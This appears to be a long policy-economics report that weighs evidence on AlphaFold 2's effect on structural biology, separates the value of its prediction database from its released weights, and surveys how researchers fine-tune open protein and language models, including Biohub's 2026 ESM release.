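Mohnen and Gans studied which proteins experimenters chose. They followed 530,495 SwissProt proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared changes in deposits between proteins with high and low coverage. Almost every protein received a prediction, so the comparison is between proteins with better and worse predictions. They adjusted for seven characteristics that might have affected deposits anyway, including a protein's length, how many papers and structures it already had, and whether it sits in a cell membrane.

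After the release, deposits rose by 41% more for a fully covered protein than for one with no coverage. For proteins that already had a structure before 2017, the figure was 64%. Hardly any protein has no coverage, so these comparisons are extreme. The corresponding differences between the best-predicted and worst-predicted quarters of proteins were 14% and 21%. The same estimates imply only about 5% more deposits for a fully covered protein than for one with the average coverage of 87%.

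Unsolved proteins did not become more likely to get a first structure after AlphaFold's release. Their yearly chance of getting one was about 0.2% before the release, and Mohnen and Gans estimate that full coverage lowered it by nearly a third. They treat this estimate with caution because the same test with a false release date of 2016 also showed a fall. First structures also shifted toward proteins with close solved relatives. Good coverage made a first structure more likely for these proteins and less likely for those remote from any solved protein.

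The kinds of structures researchers deposited also changed. In the best-predicted quarter, compared with the worst, deposits showing a new shape of a known protein rose by about 15%, while first structures from a family of related proteins fell by 23% and structures with a new kind of fold fell by 32%. Mohnen and Gans explain this by two opposing effects. A prediction reduces the reward for measuring a first structure because it already supplies much of what that structure would show. But it also gives experimenters a starting point for studying what the prediction leaves out, such as how the protein moves or binds a drug.

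Their results depend heavily on the adjustments for the seven characteristics. Without them, total deposits rose most for the proteins with the lowest coverage. Mohnen and Gans attribute this to the spread of cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins and works well on large ones that AlphaFold 2 predicts less confidently. The explanation is reasonable, but it requires a reader to trust that the adjustments remove the effect of a major change in laboratory technology that happened at about the same time.

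### Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2

In November 2025, the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, published a study supported by Google DeepMind, the company with the most to gain from a favorable result. In it, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025, *AI in Science*) tracked researchers rather than proteins. They linked papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures from 2018 to early 2025, and identified about 435,000 established researchers and 34,000 laboratories.

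The study treated a researcher's first citation of AlphaFold 2 as the moment of adoption, then compared changes in adopters' output with those of structural biologists who had not cited it, matching researchers on location, field and earlier publications. It also tracked researchers who cited other highly influential work in structural biology, some of it based on AI and some not. This second comparison helps because people who adopt any important new method may be unusually ambitious, and their output might have grown without AlphaFold 2.

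| Outcome | Change linked to AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Protein structures submitted | 45–49% more |
| Papers published | 2.5% more for researchers, 5.1% for laboratories |
| Citations received | 8.1% more for researchers, 10.4% for laboratories |
| Chance of disease-related work | 9.3% higher for researchers, no significant change for individual papers |
| Citations from patents | 22.6% more for researchers, 34.2% for laboratories |
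| Citations from clinical articles | About twice as likely for papers, no significant change for researchers or laboratories |

The rise in structures submitted was larger for AlphaFold 2 than for the other methods examined on almost every measure. The small rise in papers is less certain, because publication counts already had different trends before adoption. Laboratories that used AlphaFold 2 as a method, rather than only mentioning it, published 11.5% more, but only about a third of papers had the information needed to distinguish use from mention.

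Even after matching, the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold 2 had been submitting more structures and had more patent activity than the others. The design removes constant differences like these, but not the effects of changes that coincide with adoption. For example, a laboratory that wins a grant to study a difficult protein will probably cite AlphaFold 2 and deposit new structures in the next few years. The method would attribute to AlphaFold 2 some structures that resulted from the grant. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson accept that adopters may be more innovative or better funded, and they describe most of their results as associations.

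### Why the figures differ

| Study | What it compares | Change in structures | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | The whole field before and after the release | Almost none | Did biologists measure more or fewer structures? |
| Mohnen and Gans | Well-predicted and badly predicted proteins | 41% more, from no coverage to full | Which proteins did they choose? |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | Researchers who cited AlphaFold 2 and similar ones who did not | 45–49% more | How did the output of adopters change? |

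A 41% difference between well-predicted and badly predicted proteins can arise without any growth in the total number measured. Suppose experimenters measure 1,000 of each a year before the release, then 1,170 well-predicted and 830 badly predicted proteins a year afterward. The total is still 2,000, but the well-predicted group has gained 41% relative to the other. Mohnen and Gans write that AlphaFold 2 increased experimental activity, but their method removes any change common to all proteins, so it can't distinguish growth in the total from a shift toward well-predicted proteins. The field-wide count suggests that much of the difference came from such a shift.

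Adopters could also make large gains while the field's total output barely rises, because they are a minority. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) links about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold 2. If the researchers behind those structures produced 47% more than they otherwise would have, and nobody else produced less, the field's total would be about 7% higher. An increase of that size would be easy to mistake for ordinary variation in quarterly counts. The total would rise by less if adopters took over projects, students or equipment time that other laboratories would have used.

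The field-wide effect matters most to a funder, but it is the hardest to estimate because there is no comparable field without AlphaFold 2 to measure it against. The 45 to 49% figure is the least suitable for predicting the return on another release, since it describes people who chose the tool, presumably because it suited their work.

### Does AlphaFold broaden or narrow research?

AI tools learn from existing data, so they might draw scientists towards subjects that are already well documented. They might also make unfamiliar subjects easier to approach. The two research groups that have formally modelled how AI affects scientists' choice of subject both conclude that either effect could be stronger.

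In Sun and colleagues' model, researchers' choice of protein depends on how much a prediction raises the chance of solving familiar proteins and those remote from existing knowledge. Suppose it raises the chance from 50% to 60% for a familiar protein and from 5% to 10% for a remote one. The familiar protein is still more likely to be solved, but the remote one's chance has doubled while the familiar one's has risen by a fifth, so some researchers will switch to the remote one. Sun and colleagues think AlphaFold 2 works like this because it predicts well even for proteins without close relatives. Mohnen and Gans stress an opposing effect, that a good prediction of a remote protein gives researchers less reason to measure it.

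Sun and colleagues find that research broadened. They grouped proteins into clusters that shared at least 70% of their sequence and counted a structure as novel if nobody had worked on its cluster before. The share of novel structures per project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after the release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change appeared only among proteins with confident predictions. Papers that cited AlphaFold 2 also had a 38% higher share of novel proteins than papers from the same period that did not.

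This conflicts with Mohnen and Gans's finding that good predictions did not increase first structures. Some of the conflict comes from definitions. Mohnen and Gans use broader families, in which proteins need to share only 50% of their sequence, so a protein that is 60% identical to a solved one is novel for Sun and colleagues but belongs to a known family for Mohnen and Gans. Experimenters may have moved to proteins that were new but not very different from solved ones, which would fit both results.

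The results also depend on how each study treats the earlier decline. Sun and colleagues assume it would have continued at the same speed and count any slowing as an effect of AlphaFold 2, so they could be crediting AlphaFold 2 with a slowing that would have happened anyway. They acknowledge that the reopening of laboratories after the pandemic and the arrival of other AI models might also have contributed. Mohnen and Gans adjust for differences between proteins but do not project earlier trends forward. Their test with the false date suggests that first structures of well-predicted proteins were already becoming rarer, so they could be attributing part of an older decline to AlphaFold 2.

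The evidence that research broadened is stronger for biologists who use structures than for those who measure them. Sun and colleagues used a language model to identify papers that probably relied on structural information, and compared them with other papers about genes. By 2025, the share of attention going to genes without a measured structure was about 5 percentage points higher than expected from the comparison group. Research on long-neglected human genes also rose, by 29% compared with 2020. Hill and Stein found a similar result using different data and a different comparison group. This broadening is also consistent with Mohnen and Gans's results, because a biologist with a usable prediction can study what a protein does without waiting for anyone to measure its structure.

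According to Hill and Stein's summary, Jiarui Qian's *AI in the lab* (2026) found that structural biologists turned away from the proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts best, especially those that few other researchers need. Predictions appear to have replaced experiments on these proteins, an effect that Hill and Stein could not detect in the overall average. Mohnen and Gans suggest that replacement may dominate where confidence is very high, as in Qian's comparison, while their own measure also includes proteins for which a prediction is a useful start.

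Zhengyi Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* examines who benefits from AlphaFold 2. Hill and Stein report that, in the paper's 2026 version, highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt the model, and the citation gap between them and their colleagues widened. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson describe a 2024 version in which the gap narrowed. Until someone explains the reversal, neither version is much help in deciding whether an open model reduces the gap between researchers.

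Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that AlphaFold broadened research. They found that adopters submitted structures less similar to those already in the archive, often at lower resolution, possibly because these proteins are harder to measure. Summarising the study, the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) generalises that AI tools which map large areas of knowledge can encourage scientists to explore them. For experimental work, this claim goes further than the evidence, because researchers who already preferred unusual proteins may have been the first to adopt AlphaFold.

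The dispute matters to anyone who funds both archives and models. Structures of remote proteins and new folds help developers train the next generation of models, but the laboratories that measure them get little of that benefit. If Mohnen and Gans are right, a successful model reduces the supply of the kind of data it was trained on, and funders may need to pay specifically for experiments on remote proteins. An estimate of the model's net return would then need to include that cost.

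### The gap between basic research and drug discovery

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Early in the search for a drug, researchers test many molecules against one protein to see which bind. Hill and Stein counted such tests in ChEMBL, a public database that collects them mainly from published papers, and compared solved with unsolved proteins as before. They detected no shift in testing towards unsolved proteins up to 2024.

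Their estimate for drug research is a relative rise of 2%, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 34%. That range includes the 16 to 25% rise in basic research, so the result can't show that drug research responded less. The data are thin because only about 1% of the proteins had any recorded tests, and drug companies keep much of their early work private. The comparison would also miss any benefit for drugs aimed at proteins whose structure was already known.

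If the response really was weak, Hill and Stein think the more likely reason is that a structure isn't enough. Before a company tests thousands of molecules against a protein, it wants evidence that the protein plays a part in a disease, and biologists know little about most of the proteins whose structures AlphaFold 2 revealed. The late rise in papers linking these proteins to disease may be the first sign that biologists are filling this gap. Hill and Stein doubt another possible reason, that biologists had already solved the structures of the proteins that matter most for medicine. A programme at the US National Institutes of Health estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

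A protein's structure can help researchers design a drug, but the drug still takes years to reach patients. In 1989, researchers solved the structure of HIV protease, an enzyme they already knew the virus needed to reproduce. They used its shape to design molecules that would block it, and US regulators approved the first of these drugs in 1995. Six years was exceptionally fast, helped by special emergency rules, and 10 to 15 years is more typical. At the typical pace, a drug that began with a 2021 AlphaFold prediction would not reach patients before the 2030s.

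Other signs of medical use are early and indirect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found 267 clinical articles and 100 patents that cite papers building directly on AlphaFold 2. The doubled chance of a clinical citation applies only to papers. Among researchers and laboratories, only the group using protein-prediction methods without AI had a positive link to clinical citations. Scientific American mentions work towards a malaria vaccine that drew on the public predictions. Such cases show that the predictions are useful to medical researchers, but not how much sooner a treatment will arrive.

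AlphaFold 2 has benefited science, but the size of the benefit is hard to estimate. It made some difficult protein structures easier to solve and probably shifted basic research towards proteins that biologists had neglected. No study has shown that it increased the total amount of biological research or reduced what the field spends on experiments. Nor has any measured a gain in patients' health, and it is too early to expect one. A funder doing a cost-benefit calculation for AlphaFold 2 today would have to put a monetary value on the change in which proteins biologists study, and none of these studies provides one.

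## Was it the database or the model?

In July 2021, a biologist who wanted one of AlphaFold 2's predictions could look it up in the new AlphaFold Database or download the weights and compute it. Most studies of AlphaFold's effects don't record whether people used the database or the weights, so they measure the combined return on both. Citing AlphaFold as a success for open weights therefore requires some evidence of how much of that return came from the weights.

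### How the releases overlapped

| Date | Database | Weights and code |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 365,000 predictions, including almost all human proteins | First release, with weights for non-commercial use only |
| By early November 2021 | | AlphaFold-Multimer, for complexes of several proteins |
| December 2021 | 560,000 more, covering most of SwissProt | |
| January 2022 (probably) | | Licence allows commercial use of the weights |
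| July 2022 | More than 200 million in total | |

The dates and sizes of the database's three batches come from Hill and Stein. SBGrid, which distributes software to structural biologists, installed AlphaFold-Multimer on 4 November 2021.

The weights were not fully open at first because their licence excluded commercial use. Google DeepMind's browser notebook for running the model warned that the model's outputs were for non-commercial use too. The licence later changed to permit commercial use, while the weights stayed the same. Google DeepMind's *Releases*, a log of changes to the code, records the switch but gives no date. In Alvarez's *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*, a copy of the same change, the new terms appear alongside a file of weights labelled 19 January 2022, so the switch probably came that month.

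The database had more generous terms than the weights. EMBL-EBI's *License and Disclaimer* carries a 2021 copyright date and allows academic and commercial use. If those terms applied from the start, for about six months a company could build a product on the database's predictions but not on predictions it made with the weights. Any benefit to industry in those months more likely came from the database.

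### What counts as using AlphaFold

Neither Hill and Stein's design nor Mohnen and Gans's can separate the effect of the database from that of the model. Hill and Stein treat every protein without a measured structure as exposed from July 2021, although many did not enter the database until December. Until then, biologists could get those predictions only by running the model. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, but the quality of a prediction is the same whether a biologist looks it up or computes it.

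Ampudia Vicente and Richardson define exposure by citation, and pool citations to three papers, on the AlphaFold 2 method, the database and AlphaFold-Multimer. They distinguish using AlphaFold 2 as a method from only mentioning it, but this doesn't help much to separate use of the database from use of the model, because someone who looks up a structure and someone who retrains the model could both be using AlphaFold 2 as a method.

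Even without pooling, citations don't reliably show whether a researcher used the database or the model. The database's licence page asks users to cite the paper on the method, so a biologist who follows that request but has never run the model will look like someone who has. According to Hill and Stein, the database's hosts now suggest three references, two of them about the database, but many users will have cited only the best-known one.

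### Papers on the database and papers on the model

Frontier Economics made the most direct attempt to separate the database's contribution from the algorithm's, in a case study within its valuation of EMBL-EBI. It asked what the database had added beyond what biologists would have had with the algorithm alone. EMBL-EBI searched the text of papers from January 2018 to July 2025 and found 4,925 that mentioned the AlphaFold Database and 148,692 that mentioned the Protein Data Bank. For the algorithm, Frontier used papers that cited the AlphaFold 2 method paper or the paper on ColabFold, the browser-based version. It then compared papers that mentioned only the database with papers that cited only the algorithm.

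To compare research topics, they used the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if two groups of papers divide their attention among topics in the same proportions and 1 if they have no topic in common:

distance = (1/√2) × √[ Σ (√*pᵢ* − √*qᵢ*)² ],

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are the shares of each group's papers that deal with topic *i*. Suppose there are only two topics. A group that divides its papers equally between them is at a distance of 0.32 from a group that divides them 90 to 10, and 0.41 from one that divides them 96 to 4.

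The distance between the database papers and the algorithm papers was 0.41. As a benchmark, the consultants measured how far the topics of papers mentioning the Protein Data Bank moved between the years before and after the 2021 release, and got 0.33. The difference is statistically significant. It is more informative than either number alone because even two random samples of the same literature would score above 0, since some rare topics would appear in only one of them.

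The second measure is diversity within each group. The *effective number of topics* is

*N* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

which equals 100 for papers spread evenly over 100 topics and falls as they crowd into fewer of them. The consultants made the same calculation for the journals and preprint sites that published the papers.

| Effective number of | Database only | Algorithm only | Protein Data Bank since the release |
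|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 327 | 258 | 352 |
| Places of publication | 261 | 259 | 282 |

Database papers therefore covered a wider range of topics than algorithm papers, but appeared in an almost equally wide range of journals. Frontier Economics suggests that the range of journals may widen later, since many papers in both groups are still preprints.

The consultants also counted papers that mentioned at least one of the three resources. Excluding research on COVID-19, the number rose by 37% after the release. By the second quarter of 2025, a quarter of the papers in the count mentioned the database. But the count doesn't show that the database is clearly "supporting the generation of net new research", as Frontier Economics claims. The number of papers mentioning the Protein Data Bank fell by 1% over the same period, so all the growth came from papers that mention AlphaFold but not the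 older archive. Those papers couldn't have entered the count before July 2021, because the AlphaFold 2 paper and database didn't exist yet. A paper that mentions AlphaFold therefore adds to the growth even if a biologist would have written much the same paper in 2019, using a cruder model of the protein or none.

Frontier Economics says its evidence can't support causal statements, which would need a proper comparison group. Its client, EMBL-EBI, had an interest in the answer because it runs the database with Google DeepMind, and it supplied the list of papers that mention the database. The consultants found the database group through mentions in the text and the algorithm group through reference lists, which may explain some of the difference in topics.

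*The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures* (Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego, 2025) avoided this last problem by using citations for both the algorithm and the database. By August 2024, 15,700 articles had cited the method paper and 3,310 had cited the database paper, including 2,651 that cited both. That left 13,049 articles for the algorithm alone and 659 for the database alone. These 659, a fifth of the articles that cite the database, are unusual because they don't cite the method paper, which EMBL-EBI asks users to cite.

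Romasanta and colleagues used software to sort the articles' titles, abstracts and keywords into ten topics. The database group focused more on drug discovery, disease mechanisms and large molecular complexes, and the algorithm group on protein prediction and machine learning. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five topics, which included genetics and enzymes. The result for complexes is surprising because the database held predictions only for single proteins. Structural biologists may have looked up the parts of complexes they were measuring. Whatever the reason, a paper's topic is a poor clue to which tool its authors needed.

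They then matched each of the 659 articles with an algorithm article from the same year and, where possible, the same journal. Database articles involved fewer organisations on average (4.9 against 5.6, *p* = 0.032), which might mean that their authors had less need of a partner able to run the model. But the numbers of authors and citations did not differ significantly, and with several comparisons, one result like this could easily be chance. Romasanta and colleagues also found that Masaryk University in Brno produced the most database articles, ahead of the usual leaders, which they take as a hint that the database helps less well-equipped institutions. But Masaryk led only narrowly, with 45 articles to 44 for France's national research centre and 41 for Harvard.

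Both studies find that the two groups of papers differ in topic, though only Romasanta and colleagues report which topics each group favours. These differences could arise even if the database brought in no new biologists. Computer scientists who write about protein prediction have to cite AlphaFold 2's method paper, whether or not they use the model, but have little reason to cite the database. Their papers would make the algorithm group differ in topic from the database group and concentrate on fewer topics, which is the pattern Frontier Economics found. It is still plausible that the database widened access, because it removed the need for hardware and installation, but these studies add only a little support for that.

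They also measure the increment that matters less to a funder deciding about weights. Suppose that weights alone would have brought benefits of 60, a database alone 85, and the two together 100. Adding the database to the weights is then worth 40, but adding the weights to the database is worth only 15. Frontier Economics asked about the value of adding the database. A funder that already plans to publish its model's predictions needs to know the value of adding the weights, which neither study estimates.

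### What a lookup table cannot do

For a well-known protein, the weights may add nothing. *Protocol for deriving distance restraints from AlphaFold for use in solution NMR* is a set of laboratory instructions that starts with a search of the database. Researchers who find no entry, or want a fresh prediction, then use a web service or install the software themselves. So the value of the weights depends largely on how often biologists need something the database doesn't hold.

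Some of the proteins missing from the database are ordinary natural ones. It left out viral proteins for safety reasons and proteins longer than 2,700 amino acids because of the computing they require. Together with some very short chains, these make up about 4% of SwissProt. Other groups have filled part of the gap by running prediction models on viral proteins, and *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* lists three of the resulting collections, the largest with more than 351,000 structures. If a collection was made with AlphaFold 2's weights, the benefit to people who look up structures in it comes from the weights, even if they never run the model themselves.

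Complexes are a much larger gap. Most proteins work by binding to others, but the main database's 214 million entries in that review were all single proteins. Separate collections covered more than 47,000 pairs of human proteins and 106,000 pairs from fruit flies. But about 20,000 human proteins can form 200 million different pairs, plus groups of three or more, so a biologist studying an unusual pair will often have to compute its structure. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research* explains that the original AlphaFold 2 was not good at predicting complexes because Google DeepMind had trained it on single chains. The benefit for complexes therefore depended on a second release of weights, AlphaFold-Multimer, which Google DeepMind later updated twice.

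A database also can't contain a protein that nobody has invented yet. People who design enzymes or vaccines alter natural proteins or write entirely new sequences, and want to know how each version will fold before they make it. Hill and Stein mention researchers running the algorithm directly on such sequences. A database can't replace the weights for this work, although a hosted model might.

Users who run the model can also generate many varied predictions when the standard one fails, and keep the most promising. According to *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design*, this aggressive sampling has the best chance of success in difficult cases, but it takes much more computing.

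Retraining is a more complicated example. Google DeepMind did not publish AlphaFold 2's training code or the data it had prepared for training. The weights alone could not show whether the model had seen certain proteins in training, so *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* checked those proteins against the training list of OpenFold, an open reproduction of AlphaFold 2.

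The OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2's weights to train their own version of the model. AlphaFold 2 had been trained partly on its own predictions, and producing such predictions from scratch would have meant training an extra model first. *OpenProteinSet* describes how the team instead ran the original weights on 270,000 sequences and used the results as training examples. On 90 test cases, their model scored 73.8 out of 100 on average, and AlphaFold 2 scored 74.6. The release of the weights was a real benefit here, but a sufficiently large database of predictions could in principle have supplied most of the same examples. A database could not replace the weights for a group that wants to adapt AlphaFold 2 itself.

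### Where ColabFold belongs

ColabFold makes it even harder to separate the database's effect from the model's. Its developers modified AlphaFold 2 to need less computation with little loss of accuracy. Users can predict the structures of proteins of up to 1,000 amino acids through Google's Colaboratory service, without specialized hardware of their own. For a biologist, this is much closer to using a database than to installing a model. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools* attributes part of AlphaFold 2's popularity to easy interfaces such as ColabFold.

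ColabFold's benefits count towards the return on the weights, but their size is unknown because none of the studies discussed here counts ColabFold's users or records what they predicted. If most users predicted the structures of single natural proteins that were already in the database, ColabFold added little beyond convenience, but if most predicted complexes or altered proteins, it may account for a large part of what the weights contributed.

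The studies classify ColabFold users differently. Frontier Economics counts a citation of ColabFold as use of the algorithm, but does not report ColabFold separately. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson do not include the ColabFold paper among their three core papers, so a researcher who cites only that paper doesn't count as a direct user of AlphaFold 2. Romasanta and colleagues would not have counted such a researcher in either group.

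### How a study could separate them

The database grew in batches while the weights were available throughout, so economists could compare proteins that entered the database in December 2021 with proteins that entered in July 2022. If research on the first group rose more than research on the second in the seven months between, the likely cause would be the database entry, since anyone could already run the model on both. Seven months is short for a study of publications, but the Protein Data Bank also records when researchers collected their data, typically 11 months before they deposited the structure. The harder problem is that the better-known proteins went in first, and interest in them may have been growing faster anyway.

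The limit on length offers a cleaner comparison. A protein of 2,690 amino acids differs very little from one of 2,710, but only the shorter one has an entry. A sudden drop in research just above the limit would show how much the entry contributed. There may be too few proteins near the limit to detect a drop, and the result would not apply to ordinary proteins, because an entry saves far more trouble for a long protein than for a short one. Long chains need a great deal of memory, and SBGrid passes on advice about a setup that requested four GPUs for a protein of 2,500 amino acids.

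Both designs measure what the database added to the weights. To measure what the weights added to the database, an economist could use AlphaFold-Multimer, which let researchers predict complexes whose individual parts were already in the database. A rise in work on complexes with no similar measured structure, relative to those with one, would be due to the weights and the services built on them. An economist could also use the licence change of January 2022, which gave companies new rights over the weights but changed nothing for universities. The results would be harder to interpret, because the change came only weeks after the database's second batch and companies publish little of their early research.

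A simpler study would take a random sample of papers that cite AlphaFold, read their methods sections, and count how many researchers looked up a prediction, used ColabFold or ran their own copy. This would give the share of each kind of use, which all the citation studies lack, though it would not show what the researchers would have done without that option.

A funder whose laboratory has not yet released its model could run an experiment in which the laboratory publishes predictions for a randomly chosen half of the proteins, releases the weights some months later, and then adds the other half. Before the weights came out, the gap in research between the halves would show the effect of the database alone, unless biologists had moved from one half to the other. If the gap closed once the weights were out, people would be using them in place of the missing entries. If it stayed open, most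 biologists would not be running the model, at least for proteins of this kind. The laboratory would have to delay some useful predictions, and it would need a separate way to measure work on complexes and designed proteins, which would have no entry in either half.

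## How researchers use released weights

The value of releasing a model's weights depends on how many people run the model, retrain it or examine its internals, and on what they gain. The fullest evidence comes from language models, and it shows a wide range of uses but not how much they benefited science. There is less evidence of this kind for protein models, but biologists have found that retraining one on laboratory measurements usually improves its predictions, and they still use a model from 2022 for this.

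### What weights make possible

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, carried out the CSET study that sorted language-model research by the access it required. They chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and reviewed up to 100 of the most-cited papers that named each family in the title or abstract. Of 557 papers, 258 used a model in a way that needed its weights. They also found 137 papers that used closed models, mostly GPT-4 or Claude 3. (Some papers appear twice, so the numbers of different papers are 242 and 135.)

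| Use | What researchers do | Weights needed? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study its internal workings | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink it to run on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
| Modification | Alter it in other ways, for example to handle longer texts | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Extend its general knowledge with a large body of new text | Yes | 8% |
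| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how it runs on particular chips or devices | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send inputs and study the outputs | No | Not counted |

The shares total more than 100% because many papers used a model in several ways. The word "mostly" allows for the restricted versions that some developers of closed models offer. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for example, let users adjust only a few settings and accepted at most 512 megabytes of training data unless they asked for more. That limit was twice as high earlier in the study.

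The table shows what researchers can do with weights, but not what science gained from them. Miller and colleagues excluded papers in which researchers only prompted an open model, so their figures don't show how much of the research on open models needed the weights. The contrast with closed models is also partly due to how the papers were selected. None of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers involved fine-tuning, and the eight examples of closed-model fine-tuning come from a separate search for them. The study doesn't show what researchers would have done without the weights. A group that fine-tuned Llama 2 might otherwise have used a different model, trained a small one or dropped the project.

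The sample stops in 2024 and includes no model family released after April of that year. Because it starts from the most-cited papers, it leaves out most of the failed attempts. Most of the papers are in computer science and AI, so they are largely research on models, while a funder of biology cares more about research that uses a model to study something else. In one of the closer examples, researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks.

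Some of the benefit also reaches people who never use the original model, so counting the model's users would leave it out. In 2022, university researchers modified GPT-2 so that it needed less memory and computation to process long texts. At least seven other papers in the sample used their method, and more than 2,000 papers have cited it.

### From download to result with ESM

ESM is a family of protein language models. Its developers hide some of the amino acids in natural protein sequences and train each model to predict them, and the model learns regularities in how proteins are built. Researchers at Meta released ESM-2 in 2022, in sizes from 8 million to 15 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* (Yang, Yu and Zheng, 2026) reviews about 100 papers on ESM and its uses.

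Suppose a biologist wants an enzyme that survives higher temperatures, and has made 2,000 variants and measured how much heat each can stand. The simplest way to use ESM-2 is to extract features. For every amino acid in a sequence, the model produces a list of several hundred numbers or more that describes the amino acid in its context. The biologist averages these lists over the whole protein to get a single list, *e*, and fits an equation to the measurements:

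predicted heat tolerance = *b*₀ + *b*₁*e*₁ + *b*₂*e*₂ + …

Only the *b*s change, and the model's weights stay fixed. Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost (2024), in *Fine-tuning protein language models boosts predictions across diverse tasks*, observed that most prediction methods built on protein language models stop at this step. This step least requires downloading the weights, because a hosted model can return the same features.

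Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, *W*, together with the *b*s, to make the total squared error as small as possible:

Σ (measured value − predicted value given *W* and *b*)².

Retraining the model changes its features to suit the task. This takes much more computing than leaving them fixed, and a large model can end up memorising a small set of measurements, so many groups retrain only part of the model. *Decoding enzyme-substrate interaction topology reveals principles underlying catalytic efficiency and mutational outcomes* (2026) describes a method that retrains only the last two layers of a 150-million-parameter ESM-2. With either approach, the biologist finally scores thousands of untested variants, makes the most promising ones and measures them.

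Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, tested how much fine-tuning helps. They used 31 datasets, each from a laboratory experiment that measured a property, such as stability or enzyme activity, of many variants of one protein. They fine-tuned five sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on each dataset, producing 155 models. Fine-tuning gave systematically better predictions than feature extraction.

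Accuracy rose with model size up to about 650 million parameters, then levelled off. The 3-billion-parameter model did no better and sometimes slightly worse. Vieira and colleagues had left out datasets with 15,000 or more measurements to reduce computation, and their feature-extraction tests suggest that large models need a lot of data to outperform smaller ones. For a group with more data, accuracy may therefore keep rising beyond 650 million parameters.

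Results from other tests differ on which model size performs best. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* also reports that performance peaks at 650 million parameters, for predicting the effects of mutations in 94 human proteins. But in *Precise prediction of hotspot residues in protein–RNA complexes using graph attention networks*, larger versions of ESM-2 generally predicted more accurately, up to the 3-billion-parameter model. The best size affects who benefits from a release, since models above a billion parameters tend to need several high-end GPUs.

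Fine-tuning can matter most when the variants differ very little. Rodrigues, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of pre-trained embeddings in machine-guided protein design*, used 293,000 variants of the outer shell of a virus that carries genes into patients' cells. Another group had already tested in the laboratory whether each variant could form a working particle. The shell protein has 735 amino acids, and all the changes fall within a stretch of 28, so they barely alter a summary of the whole protein. Rodrigues and colleagues got their best results by fine-tuning, but methods without it also did well. With features from ProtBERT, another protein language model, a small neural network classified 87% of variants correctly, and 93% after a standard transformation of the features. Guessing would have got about half right. The return on fine-tuning is its improvement over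 a baseline of at least 93%, not over guessing.

A fine-tuned model may also fail outside the range of its training data. *Protein stability prediction by fine-tuning a protein language model* describes an ESM-2 model fine-tuned on the measured stability of small protein domains. The model worked on small domains unlike those it had seen, but did worse than the best existing methods on larger proteins. Better results after fine-tuning also don't always mean the model has learned what makes a protein work. *Boosting In-Silicon Directed Evolution with Fine-Tuned Protein Language Model and Tree Search* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a few dozen sequences greatly improved a small ESM-2's results in simulated evolution. Sequences from the worst-performing fifth of the data helped about as much as a random sample, so the model had probably learned what that family of proteins looks like, which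 is useful but doesn't identify the family's best member.

All these tests measure how well a model predicts results that already exist. An economist would need to know how many experiments the predictions save, or how many good proteins a laboratory finds that it would otherwise have missed.

### Biohub's release of May 2026

The latest ESM release includes new laboratory tests. In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, announced three linked resources. ESMC is a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. ESMFold2 uses ESMC to predict the structures of proteins and the complexes they form. The ESM Atlas is a database of 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures, several times larger than the AlphaFold Database.

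Biologists can look up a prediction, run the models on Biohub's website or download the weights. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the page that accompanies the code, recommends the website for ordinary predictions and the download for people who want to customise or fine-tune a model. The licence allows commercial use.

Biohub's researchers tested ESMFold2 by using it to design proteins that bind to five targets in cancer and immunology, then making the proteins. Between 36% and 88% of the compact designs bound to their target, depending on the target, as did 15% to 29% of those derived from antibodies. One set of designs restored the signalling of immune cells in laboratory tests. These rates are impressive, but Biohub developed the model, chose the targets and did the work, so the results don't show how well an outside group would do with the downloaded weights.

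They also lack a comparison with other models that biologists could already use, which is needed to measure an incremental return. Sergey Ovchinnikov, a computational biologist at MIT, told Nature's news team that open models Biohub had not directly compared with ESMFold2 were also good at predicting how proteins interact (reprinted in Scientific American as *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*). He still expected wide use because the release has no commercial restrictions, and he regarded the Atlas as a supplement to the AlphaFold Database. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University wanted to know how well ESMFold2 handles proteins very different from known ones, a weakness of the first ESMFold.

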